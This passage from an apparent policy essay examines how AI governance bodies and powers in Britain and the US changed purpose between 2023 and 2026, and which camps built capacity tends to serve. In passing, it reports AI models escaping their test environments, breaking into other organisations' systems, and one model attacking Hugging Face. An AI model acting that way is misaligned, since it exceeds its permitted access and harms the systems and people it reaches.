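Sunstein thinks incompletely theorized agreements are well suited to a legal system that must treat earlier decisions as fixed points. The American sentencing commission similarly got around its members' disagreements by basing its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had previously given.

In a 2007 critique of Sunstein, Yavar Bathaee objects that if a court doesn't have to follow its own precedents closely, an agreement on one case settles very little, because the next judges can bring in their own theory. Bathaee thinks this is a serious problem even for the US Supreme Court, which can overrule its earlier readings of the Constitution.

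The objection is stronger against a new agency. A new testing office has no past practice to average, and its directors may have no duty to follow their predecessors' decisions. Suppose all four backers agree that the office should recommend delaying a model that helps novices make a chemical weapon. A year later, another model gives the same help, but only to people with a chemistry degree. If the first decision were binding, the backers would argue about whether the two cases were alike. Otherwise, they would have to start again, and whoever controlled the office could ignore the earlier decision.

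Bathaee proposes that courts define their decisions precisely, so that later judges have less room to impose a theory. A testing office could similarly publish the reasons for each recommendation and the threshold it applied. This would make a change of course easier to notice, though it wouldn't prevent one.

Precedent also has a drawback. Israel's religious status quo lasted for decades, even though much of it was only custom, and it mainly benefited those who first shaped it. Binding precedent would make an AI agreement more dependable for all the camps, but would also give a lasting advantage to whoever controlled the office when it made its first decisions.

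### Why some deferrals worked out better

The Declaration probably did the least harm to any of its supporters because it gave nobody power over the others, which is also why it achieved less than many of them hoped. In the other three cases, somebody had to make decisions, such as licensing a reactor or refusing a divorce, while the main question was still open, and together those decisions answered it. A testing office would be more like the Declaration if it only published measurements, and more like the AEC if it could delay a release.

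The type of dispute also matters. Lerner uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between conflicts over more or less of something, which people can settle by splitting the difference, and either-or conflicts, which they can't. Israelis could not divide the question of whether their state was religious or secular as easily as Congress could divide the AEC's tasks between two agencies. Some AI disputes are about more or less, such as how many weeks of testing a model needs, but whether anyone should build superintelligence at all is much closer to either-or.

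Lerner thinks deferral worked as well as it did in India, Ireland and Israel because all three developed parliaments and courts strong enough to handle the conflict. She warns that in a fragile state, an unresolved dispute can be like a live grenade. American AI policy has strong courts behind it, but the testing office is small, new and short of money.

Four cases can't show how often deferral works, and these were chosen because they are well known and easy to compare with AI. A different four might suggest a different lesson. Lerner's three countries all stayed democratic, so they leave out cases where a postponed dispute later destroyed the democracy. Nobody knows what would have happened if the Knesset had forced through a constitution in 1950, or if Congress had created a separate nuclear regulator in 1954. People also disagree about which outcomes were good, and an Orthodox Israeli,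 for example, may see the religious status quo as a great success.

These cases also unfolded slowly compared with AI. Congress took 20 years to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's conflicting jobs, and Indians were still arguing about Article 44 of their constitution after 75 years.

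## What happened to AI governance bodies and powers when their holders changed?

AI governance instruments are new, but several have already passed from their creators to people with other aims. Britain's testing institute went from a Conservative government to a Labour one in July 2024. In January 2025, Donald Trump's administration inherited the American institute from Joe Biden's, along with chip export controls and much older emergency powers that Biden's officials had applied to AI companies.

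### The UK AI Safety Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the international AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. According to eWeek, the institute's stated goal was to explore all the risks of AI, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the possibility that humanity might lose control of AI completely. That range included the main worries of both ethics advocates and people who want to halt AI development.

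Labour kept the institute when it won power. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release for his speech, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Ministers also hoped that the institute would speed up the adoption of AI by raising public confidence in it, which is roughly what accelerationists want a testing office to do.

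Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. The UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that ten days later he told MPs the new name better described what the team had always worked on, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias and discrimination. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, also said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, ethics advocates lost little research, but they did lose a public commitment they could have held the institute to.

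In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said he was deeply concerned. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the military partnership, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses, so using them in defence could endanger national security.

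The institute went on testing frontier models and kept the most extreme risk on its list. In his statement, Kyle cited a warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and he called the institute critical to dealing with it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, by mid-2026 the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. The institute has no regulatory powers, but its findings inform regulation, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. It has also moved closer to the intelligence services. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director.

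Safety advocates who supported the institute in 2023 have therefore got much of what they wanted, while ethics advocates have got very little.

The change of government may not have been the main cause. Labour kept the old name for seven months and dropped it a few weeks after Trump took office. International politics had also shifted. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* points out that the "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 had become the "AI Action Summit" when it met in Paris in February 2025, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Kyle spoke in Munich days later. No official document gives American pressure as the reason for the new name, so that explanation is only a plausible guess.

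### The US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up its own institute inside NIST in 2023. The institute soon reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that these agreements didn't require anyone to publish the results and that other frontier developers had not signed.

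In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. CAISI's mission still includes security tests and assessments of adversaries' systems. Lutnick also told it to act as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research, and to help guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

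The safety advocate had supported the office partly so that governments could restrain developers when they needed to. She would hardly have voted for its new orders to argue against regulation abroad.

Still, the office never stopped testing. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an announcement from an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie welcomed the change as the same core mission under a new name. A year later, two people familiar with the office told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still the office's head of AI safety.

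In 2026, the office's standing went up and down within months:

- **April.** The White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the office.
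- **May.** The office announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented this as a change of heart at the White House. The Commerce Department then took details of the agreements off its website without explanation.
- **June.** The administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models.
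- **July.** Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.
- **October.** The White House planned to bring in three of the office's senior officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, cites a White House official who blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

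By November, the office had a new name, CAISSI, and still had no permanent head. The director of NIST was filling in.

The office did take on a larger role. By the time of the May agreements, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so evaluators could see what the underlying model could do. The agreements let evaluators from other agencies take part and allowed testing in classified settings.

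But the office had very little influence over the biggest decision of the year. In mid-2026, the government forced Anthropic to take a model offline because of its hacking abilities. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. It also reports that the outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president. Nobody in the government or at the companies had a legal duty to listen to the office. In the illustrative calculation of option value, capacity was worth building because the government used it to respond well, but in this case the government made its decision largely without using the capacity it had.

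People disagree about whether moving closer to the White House will help the US center for AI safety. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Others thought the office might gain prominence and perhaps money. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

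The halt to publishing may matter more than the change of name, because only officials can use a secret measurement. A public one is useful to every camp, like Besley and Persson's courts. The halt isn't total, since NIST has released the draft guide to measuring uplift for comment. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the office, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

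Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, was one of those who objected. In a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that published research helps American companies compete and warns businesses about security holes in Chinese models. A safety advocate would want the same reports for different reasons, so she still had an ally because of the original agreement between the camps.

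Some members of the House science committee have discussed moving the office to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict between promotion and safety. Energy, War and State also have their own purposes, and whichever department gets the office would probably influence what it tests.

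### The Defense Production Act and the supply-chain label

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president make companies fill the government's orders before others and collect information from industry. Early in the Covid pandemic, Trump used it to get ventilators, and Biden used it to ease a shortage of baby formula.

Biden applied the information power to AI in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the models' weights, and what their safety tests found. Safety advocates welcomed the reports, while Republican critics called the order a misuse of an emergency power. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the Act stayed in force.

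In February 2026, Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The company's model, Claude, already ran on the military's classified networks, but Anthropic's terms ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to agree. If it refused, he might use the Act to force it to supply the model, or declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

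The Pentagon said that it had no plans for either forbidden use, and that a private contractor shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democracy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other implied that Anthropic endangered it.

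Anthropic refused. Hegseth didn't carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the supply-chain label. Congress had authorized that label to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and Anthropic appears to have been the first American company to receive it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the label under one statute, along with Trump's order to the agencies. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label under the other statute while it considered the case. It thought the government's interest in choosing its AI suppliers during a war outweighed Anthropic's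 likely financial losses.

The same Act had served a safety advocate's purpose in 2023 and a security hawk's in 2026, but Biden's order did little to make the later use possible. He used the Act's power to collect information. Forcing Anthropic to supply a model would have required a different part of the law, which Hegseth would have had anyway. In the control model, Hegseth is a rival certain to have the instrument (*r* = 1), so Biden's supporters could not have prevented the threat by refusing to use the Act. Using it may still have made it seem more normal to apply the Act to AI companies.

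### Chip export controls

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It argued that China would use them to modernise its armed forces, design weapons and commit human rights abuses. Security hawks were the main backers. Many safety and halt advocates also came to support the controls, because a government that can track and restrict chips has some control over who trains frontier models.

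Trump first tightened the controls. In April 2025, his administration required a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened so that it could keep selling there. The administration reversed course that summer, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25% share.

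Supporters argued that Chinese developers who buy American chips remain dependent on American technology and have less reason to build up Chinese suppliers. This is a serious argument about national advantage, but it doesn't explain the fee, because a payment to the US Treasury wouldn't make a chip less useful to China's military. Critics also noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export-control statute bars the government from charging for licence applications.

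The US government also let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. The Department of Commerce said the sales would promote "continued American AI dominance". The original restriction partly survived, since the December decision on China left out the Blackwell chips. But officials who had inherited a power to deny sales were now also using it to raise money and win customers.

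Transformer reports that in 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, models made by the American company Anthropic. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on the government's growing control of AI, says that sweeping controls took Fable 5 off the market altogether. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, but doesn't name the legal power it used. The suspension is therefore well established, but the evidence that the administration used export controls comes mainly from Transformer and Leicht.

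In January 2025, Biden's officials issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Trump's Commerce Department scrapped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but a year later it was apparently using the same export-control law to take more drastic action.

Anthropic got the model back on the market after several rounds of negotiation. Leicht writes that the company had to explain its classifiers, the automatic filters that make Fable refuse dangerous requests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer.

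The government used a trade power to withhold a dangerous model until the developer had shown that its safeguards worked. A safety advocate might approve of that result, but she had wanted a testing office to bring it about, and the officials who held the trade power had mostly campaigned against AI regulation. Leicht thinks the administration overreacted because it felt left out of Anthropic's plans. If so, the advocate can't count on the same response to the next dangerous model, and a developer can't predict what would satisfy the government.

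### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than 17 months after he revoked Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but the emphasis moved from AI safety to AI security, and from requirements to cooperation.

| | Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
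| What developers do | Report to the government, under the Defense Production Act | Offer access to models voluntarily |
| Which models | Those trained with very large amounts of computing | Those that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Who decides or collects | Commerce Department | National Security Agency |
| Main concern | A broad range of harms | Cybersecurity |

The National Security Agency (NSA) has intercepted foreign communications and protected government ones since 1952. The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives it a central place in AI policy. Under the order, several agencies develop secret tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30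 days before sharing it with other trusted partners that the government helps choose, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

NIST has only a consulting role. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft did not even include the commerce secretary, who oversees NIST, among the officials to consult. The draft also gave the government up to 90 days with each model, while some in the industry wanted 14. Leicht credits the shorter final period to a campaign by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and an opponent of heavy AI regulation. The accelerationists won that concession but did not keep the NSA out.

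The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the secret threshold covers too few models, or if 30 days isn't long enough. The order provided no new funding.

Leicht has almost the opposite worry. He argues that once the NSA sees models first, officials will realise they can delay a release without forbidding it, by running the tests slowly or calling the company back on Monday instead of Friday. He thinks developers will go along, because after the Fable episode no sensible company would risk releasing a frontier model without asking. If he is right, a voluntary process could work much like a licence, but without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing law might include.

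His prediction had some early support. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 models when the administration asked it to, and Anthropic stopped an expansion of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model. The Federation of American Scientists says that the order contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The administration also kept the voluntary testing framework secret after finishing it in August, CBS News reported, so outsiders could not easily tell how much discretion officials had.

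### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a series of incidents in which models had reached outside their test environments, some of them breaking into other organisations' systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

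1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the others.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, although the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

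In early December, the companies agreed on dates with a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls, Stan reports. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. Jay Clayton chairs the task force. He is the director of national intelligence, and Trump also made him his AI czar in October. One of Clayton's deputies is Emil Michael, who represented the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic.

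The accord doesn't explain what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave room for these problems.

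In form, the accord mostly continues Biden's approach. Leading companies also made voluntary safety promises in 2023, and they agreed to share information with the new institute at the Commerce Department. But the intelligence director now chairs the body that negotiates with them. Safety advocates and security hawks can both support audits but may want the auditors to look for different things, and the signatories left the details for later.

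### How often did the purpose change?

Five of these instruments have a long enough record to compare. Executive Order 14409 and the accord don't, because the administration that created them still controls both.

| Instrument | Earlier purpose | Later use | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Explore all AI risks, including bias | Study security risks and crime | Frontier testing and concern about loss of control |
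| US institute | Test and promote AI safety | Test for security threats, support industry and resist foreign regulation | Frontier testing and a core of expert staff |
| Defense Production Act | Obtain safety reports | Threaten to force a company to supply the military | The statute, but not the reports |
| Supply-chain label | Keep adversaries' technology out of military systems | Penalise an American developer | The statute, while courts consider its limits |
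| Chip export controls | Deny China advanced chips | Raise revenue, promote sales and reportedly block an American model | Limits on the newest chips |

Four of the five changed purpose. The British institute is closer to continuity, because it dropped one subject and otherwise carried on. None of the five changed only its name, although Kyle came close to saying the British institute had. Someone who cares mainly about the technical staff's daily work might count both institutes as continuity, leaving three that changed purpose and two that didn't. The American evaluators kept testing models for dangerous abilities through two changes of name and several changes of leadership, but their superiors changed who saw the results and what the government did with them.

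Four out of five can't be used as the chance of hostile redirection (*d*) in the control model, because a changed purpose isn't always a hostile one. The suspension of Anthropic's model may have pleased safety advocates, but it gave accelerationists who had welcomed Trump's election reason for alarm. The supply-chain label, by contrast, punished a developer for insisting on limits that many safety and ethics advocates support.

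Elections also explain less than the count suggests, because several of the largest changes came under a single president. Trump's administration cut back federal oversight of AI in 2025. Then, after powerful hacking models appeared, it signed testing agreements, created a role for the NSA and took a model off the market in 2026. Bullock told Transformer that he expects this pattern to continue, with quiet periods followed by a sudden rush to strengthen the testing office after something frightening happens. A camp estimating its chance of control therefore has to consider how its allies in government might change their minds, as well as who will win the next election.

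The more forceful powers in the table didn't depend on a coalition for AI governance. The Defense Production Act is older than the field of AI, and Congress wrote the supply-chain and export-control statutes for other purposes. If advocates had refused to support any AI instrument in 2023, all of these powers would still have existed. The two bodies created for AI had the least power and changed in less alarming ways. This fits the idea that an office is safer to share if it can only measure, but it could also mean that nobody thought the institutes were worth fighting over.

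These five cases are a weak basis for a general rule. They come from two countries, and four of them happened under one unusual American administration. They also made the news, which a quiet continuation of the same work rarely does. Testing institutes in Japan, Singapore and Canada might show a different pattern. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six AI governance arrangements and cautions that so few cases can suggest patterns but can't establish causes. That caution applies more strongly here, because the four American changes share a president, a set of advisers and a period of very rapid progress in AI, and nobody can yet separate their effects.

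## Whose ends does built capacity tend to serve?

Most of the AI governance instruments that changed hands between 2023 and 2026 also changed purpose, but the record is too short to show which camp usually benefits. People who have thought about this give at least six different answers, based less on recent events than on the incentives of whoever is in charge.

### People who want to race

Suppose a government can see every large training run and has the legal power to stop one. The race continues if officials do nothing. To hold development back, they must decide to stop a run, defend that decision against companies and allies, and repeat this for the next run.

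Barnett and Scher's comparison of four possible futures fits this argument. They list "easy to implement (default)" among the advantages of a light-touch future, in which governments mostly leave companies alone. They call a halt difficult to implement, and it might also have to last for decades. They want a halt that could survive changes of government better than the nuclear deal with Iran, which Trump abandoned three years after Obama's administration negotiated it.

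Capacity built to halt AI development would also help a country trying to win the AI race. In the future that Barnett and Scher call the US National Project, the American government takes control of AI development, keeps the technology from other countries and tries to build superintelligence first. They consider this extremely dangerous, but acknowledge that export controls, secure model weights and protected research secrets would help both the project and a halt. They also mention chip-location tracking as a possible way to protect the American lead. A security hawk who inherited these measures from halt advocates could start such a project years earlier.

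People who want to race need the capacity less than people who want a halt. Companies are already racing without it, but nobody can enforce a halt without knowing where the chips are. Building it could make a halt possible, though still unlikely, while changing the race only a little. Barnett and Scher add that merging the leading developers into one project would leave the government with fewer organisations to stop if it later changed its mind.

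Inaction also favours some competitors in the AI race over others. It suits companies that want to compete freely, but not a national project, which would take enormous effort. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years.

### People who want restraint

Some critics of nuclear regulation expect the opposite bias. They argue that everyone blames an official who approves a reactor that melts down, while nobody notices the cheap electricity lost when she rejects a safe one. Cochrane (2021) stresses that staff at America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tend to strongly favour nuclear power, but they get no credit for approving plants and "own any problems".

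Cochrane gives the example of the Sequoyah plant. Construction began in 1968 and was supposed to finish in 1973 for $300 million. The plant opened in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. A 1974 government study counted 23 cases in which new requirements had forced the builders to add something or to tear out and rebuild existing work.

Crawford (2021) summarises a book by Jack Devanney on why nuclear power, once seen as the energy of the future, supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity. In *conflict of interest yes please*, Devanney argues that a regulator that considers only safety and has the final say guarantees stagnation. He would rather let the market balance safety against the benefits of nuclear power, but if an agency must decide, he wants it to weigh both. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and it usually put promotion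 first.

An AI licensing agency would face similar incentives. Its officials would hear about every attack that an approved model assisted, but would never know which patients a rejected model might have helped cure.

Despite its caution, the NRC was still vulnerable to presidential intervention. In the May 2025 White House order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Trump faulted it for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" and complained that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Executive Orders Undercut Nuclear Regulatory Commission Authority to Protect Public Safety* (2025) said that his orders all but nullified the commission's independence. A cautious regulator may therefore stop serving people who want restraint, even after doing so for decades.

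A testing office also differs from the NRC in what happens when officials do nothing. Nobody can open a reactor without the NRC's approval, so delay keeps the reactor from opening. Most AI testers have no veto, so if they do nothing, the company releases its model. Inaction can therefore favour either side, depending on whether the law requires approval.

This legal default can matter a great deal. Suppose officials have a 30% chance each year of agreeing on anything. A halt they must renew every year has a 3% chance of lasting three years, while one that continues until they agree to lift it has a 34% chance, even if they lift it the first time they agree. But a halt that stayed in law would restrain only honest developers if officials stopped checking data centres.

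### The security services

Leicht expects control to move towards the intelligence agencies whichever camp builds the capacity. He calls this *securitisation*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains the term as recasting an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may deal with it outside ordinary politics.

In Leicht's account, the process repeats itself:

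1. An alarming incident leads officials to demand control over one particular danger, such as hacking or the theft of models.
2. Companies comply even when no law obliges them to, because they fear something worse and are often alarmed themselves.
3. Critics get the harshest measures softened, but some of the restrictions remain.
4. Officials classify the relevant information. Intelligence agencies can then argue that only they know enough to handle the next danger, and outsiders can't check whether this is true.

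Early access strengthens the agencies' position. A critic in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) points out that, under the June 2026 executive order, developers can decline to hand over a model but can't stop the NSA from labelling it dangerous or see the test used to justify the label.

The NSA also wants to use the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency has been experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA therefore has to assess the danger from models that are very good at hacking, while it would also like to have them as tools. According to the Congressional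 Research Service, a separate presidential memorandum directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

Leicht thinks safety advocates and accelerationists would both lose. After an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research were among those who examined what went wrong. Safety advocates would trust an ill-equipped intelligence agency much less than these groups, and would have less chance to dispute its conclusions. Accelerationists would face refusals they couldn't predict, especially for open models, because anyone who downloads one can train away its safeguards. Leicht still expects many people to applaud each step, because each would respond to a real danger.

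There is a good deal of evidence against him. Trump rejected an earlier draft of the order hours before the signing, fearing it would hinder America's lead. In August, the White House told developers that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the same day, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole planet to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The September accord that Mascellino describes relies on companies' own controls and boards. Even the NSA isn't always in charge, since parts of it lost access to Mythos 5 when the Commerce Department restricted the model.

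Leicht himself offers a counterexample. The civilian testing office seemed close to being shut down, then regained a role because its staff were good at their work. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, from March 2025, he denied that AI's move into national security was inevitable, but by August 2026 he expected it to happen.

He could reply that these setbacks fit his account, because he expects officials to overreach and then partly retreat. But if both advances and retreats count as evidence for securitisation, it's hard to say what would count against it. A clearer test is whether the NSA still decides which models are dangerous after a year or two without a frightening incident.

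### Large AI companies

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of *regulatory capture* in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek out regulation and that it mainly benefits them, often by keeping out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

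Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. Suppose a licensing rule protects five AI companies from new competitors and earns each an extra $500 million a year. If 300 million customers each pay $10 more because of the rule, they lose $3 billion, which is more than the $2.5 billion the companies gain. But each company can afford a large team of lobbyists, while hardly any customer will write to Congress about $10.

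An essay in UnHerd reports that technology companies spent a record $61.5 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and had about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. It adds that policymakers rely on those lobbyists for much of their expertise.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) warned that licensing AI development would entrench the leading companies. He was responding to a white paper on frontier AI regulation, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Howard argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always help someone do harm, so a regulator who wants to rule this out must keep the full model away from the public, who would get only a restricted service. Employees of the licensed companies would keep full access and could use it to build the next model faster. Newcomers would need a licensing board's permission to catch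 up, and that board might become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard also argues that governments can't enforce limits on training, because volunteers could link their gaming computers and train a model together. If so, licences would protect the leading companies less than he fears, although a start-up that needs investors could hardly break the law so openly.

Recent events don't fit simple capture very well either. RUSI reports that the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models applied only to foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, but that Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. A regulator that served the leading companies would have been unlikely to impose such restrictions. RUSI thinks the greater danger is that the government will capture the companies, since without shared standards each has to bargain alone. But it adds that companies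 the government trusts with early access may gain an advantage over competitors and win more contracts. Favoured companies may therefore benefit even when the industry as a whole doesn't.

### Anyone but AI ethics advocates

Some AI ethics advocates expect to lose no matter which other camp wins. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) argues that politicians use "safety" to unite people who fear extinction with people who worry about workers and civil rights. The resulting policies consist mainly of standards, reports and audits. Activists can demand a better audit of a system that monitors warehouse workers, but they have little opportunity to question whether the workers should be monitored at all.

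Chen draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. Harry Truman's administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless" violence by white mobs. In Murakawa's account, this made police violence seem legitimate as long as officers followed procedure. Reformers ended up modernising police departments, which helped fill American prisons. Her account shows how a promise of safety can strengthen the institutions its supporters wanted to restrain, but it can't show that this will happen with AI. The British testing institute's decision to stop working on bias is more direct evidence.

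Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, is somewhat more hopeful. A model could satisfy California's SB 1047, which was about mass casualties and huge financial losses, and still discriminate in ways that violate the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Wang calls safety a *boundary object*, something groups can work on together without agreeing on what it means. Other camps can therefore redefine safety, but ethics advocates can fight over the definition too, much as civil rights groups helped to strengthen the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. This would be harder with a testing office whose work is secret or whose mission doesn't mention discrimination.

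### Nobody in particular

Winter and Bullock doubt that capacity has to favour anyone. They take seriously the danger that a government might use it to entrench itself or punish its enemies. But they argue that many policies would help a government protect its citizens without equally helping it threaten them. They can imagine an agency's skill at safety testing leading to harm, but consider this unlikely.

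They therefore left out any expansion of emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act. Cutting a company out of military supply chains or forcing it to change a model could be necessary in a real emergency, but they thought the Pentagon appeared to be abusing such powers in its dispute with Anthropic.

The distinction is useful, but it concerns governments and citizens rather than the camps. A testing office could respect everyone's rights and still serve one camp's ends at another's expense, because the camps want different things from the same honestly reported result.

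### Five instruments compared

The table shows when each group gains, compared with a world where nobody had built the instrument. "Used" means officials do what the founding law describes. "Idle" means the instrument exists but officials take no action with it. "Abused" means officials hide results, reward friends or punish opponents. The judgments are rough and assume an American administration like the present one, because the gains from abuse depend heavily on who is in charge.

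| Instrument | Halt advocates | Safety advocates | Accelerationists | Security hawks | AI ethics advocates | Large AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation office | Used | Used | Used, idle, abused | Used, abused | None | Used, idle, abused |
| Reporting duty | Used | Used | None | Used, abused | None | Abused* |
| Chip tracking | Used, idle | Used, idle | None | Used, idle, abused | None | Abused* |
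| Security of model weights | Used | Used | Used | Used, abused | None | Used, abused |
| Emergency power | Used | Used | Used | Used, idle, abused | Used | Used, abused* |

\* Only companies that the administration favours.

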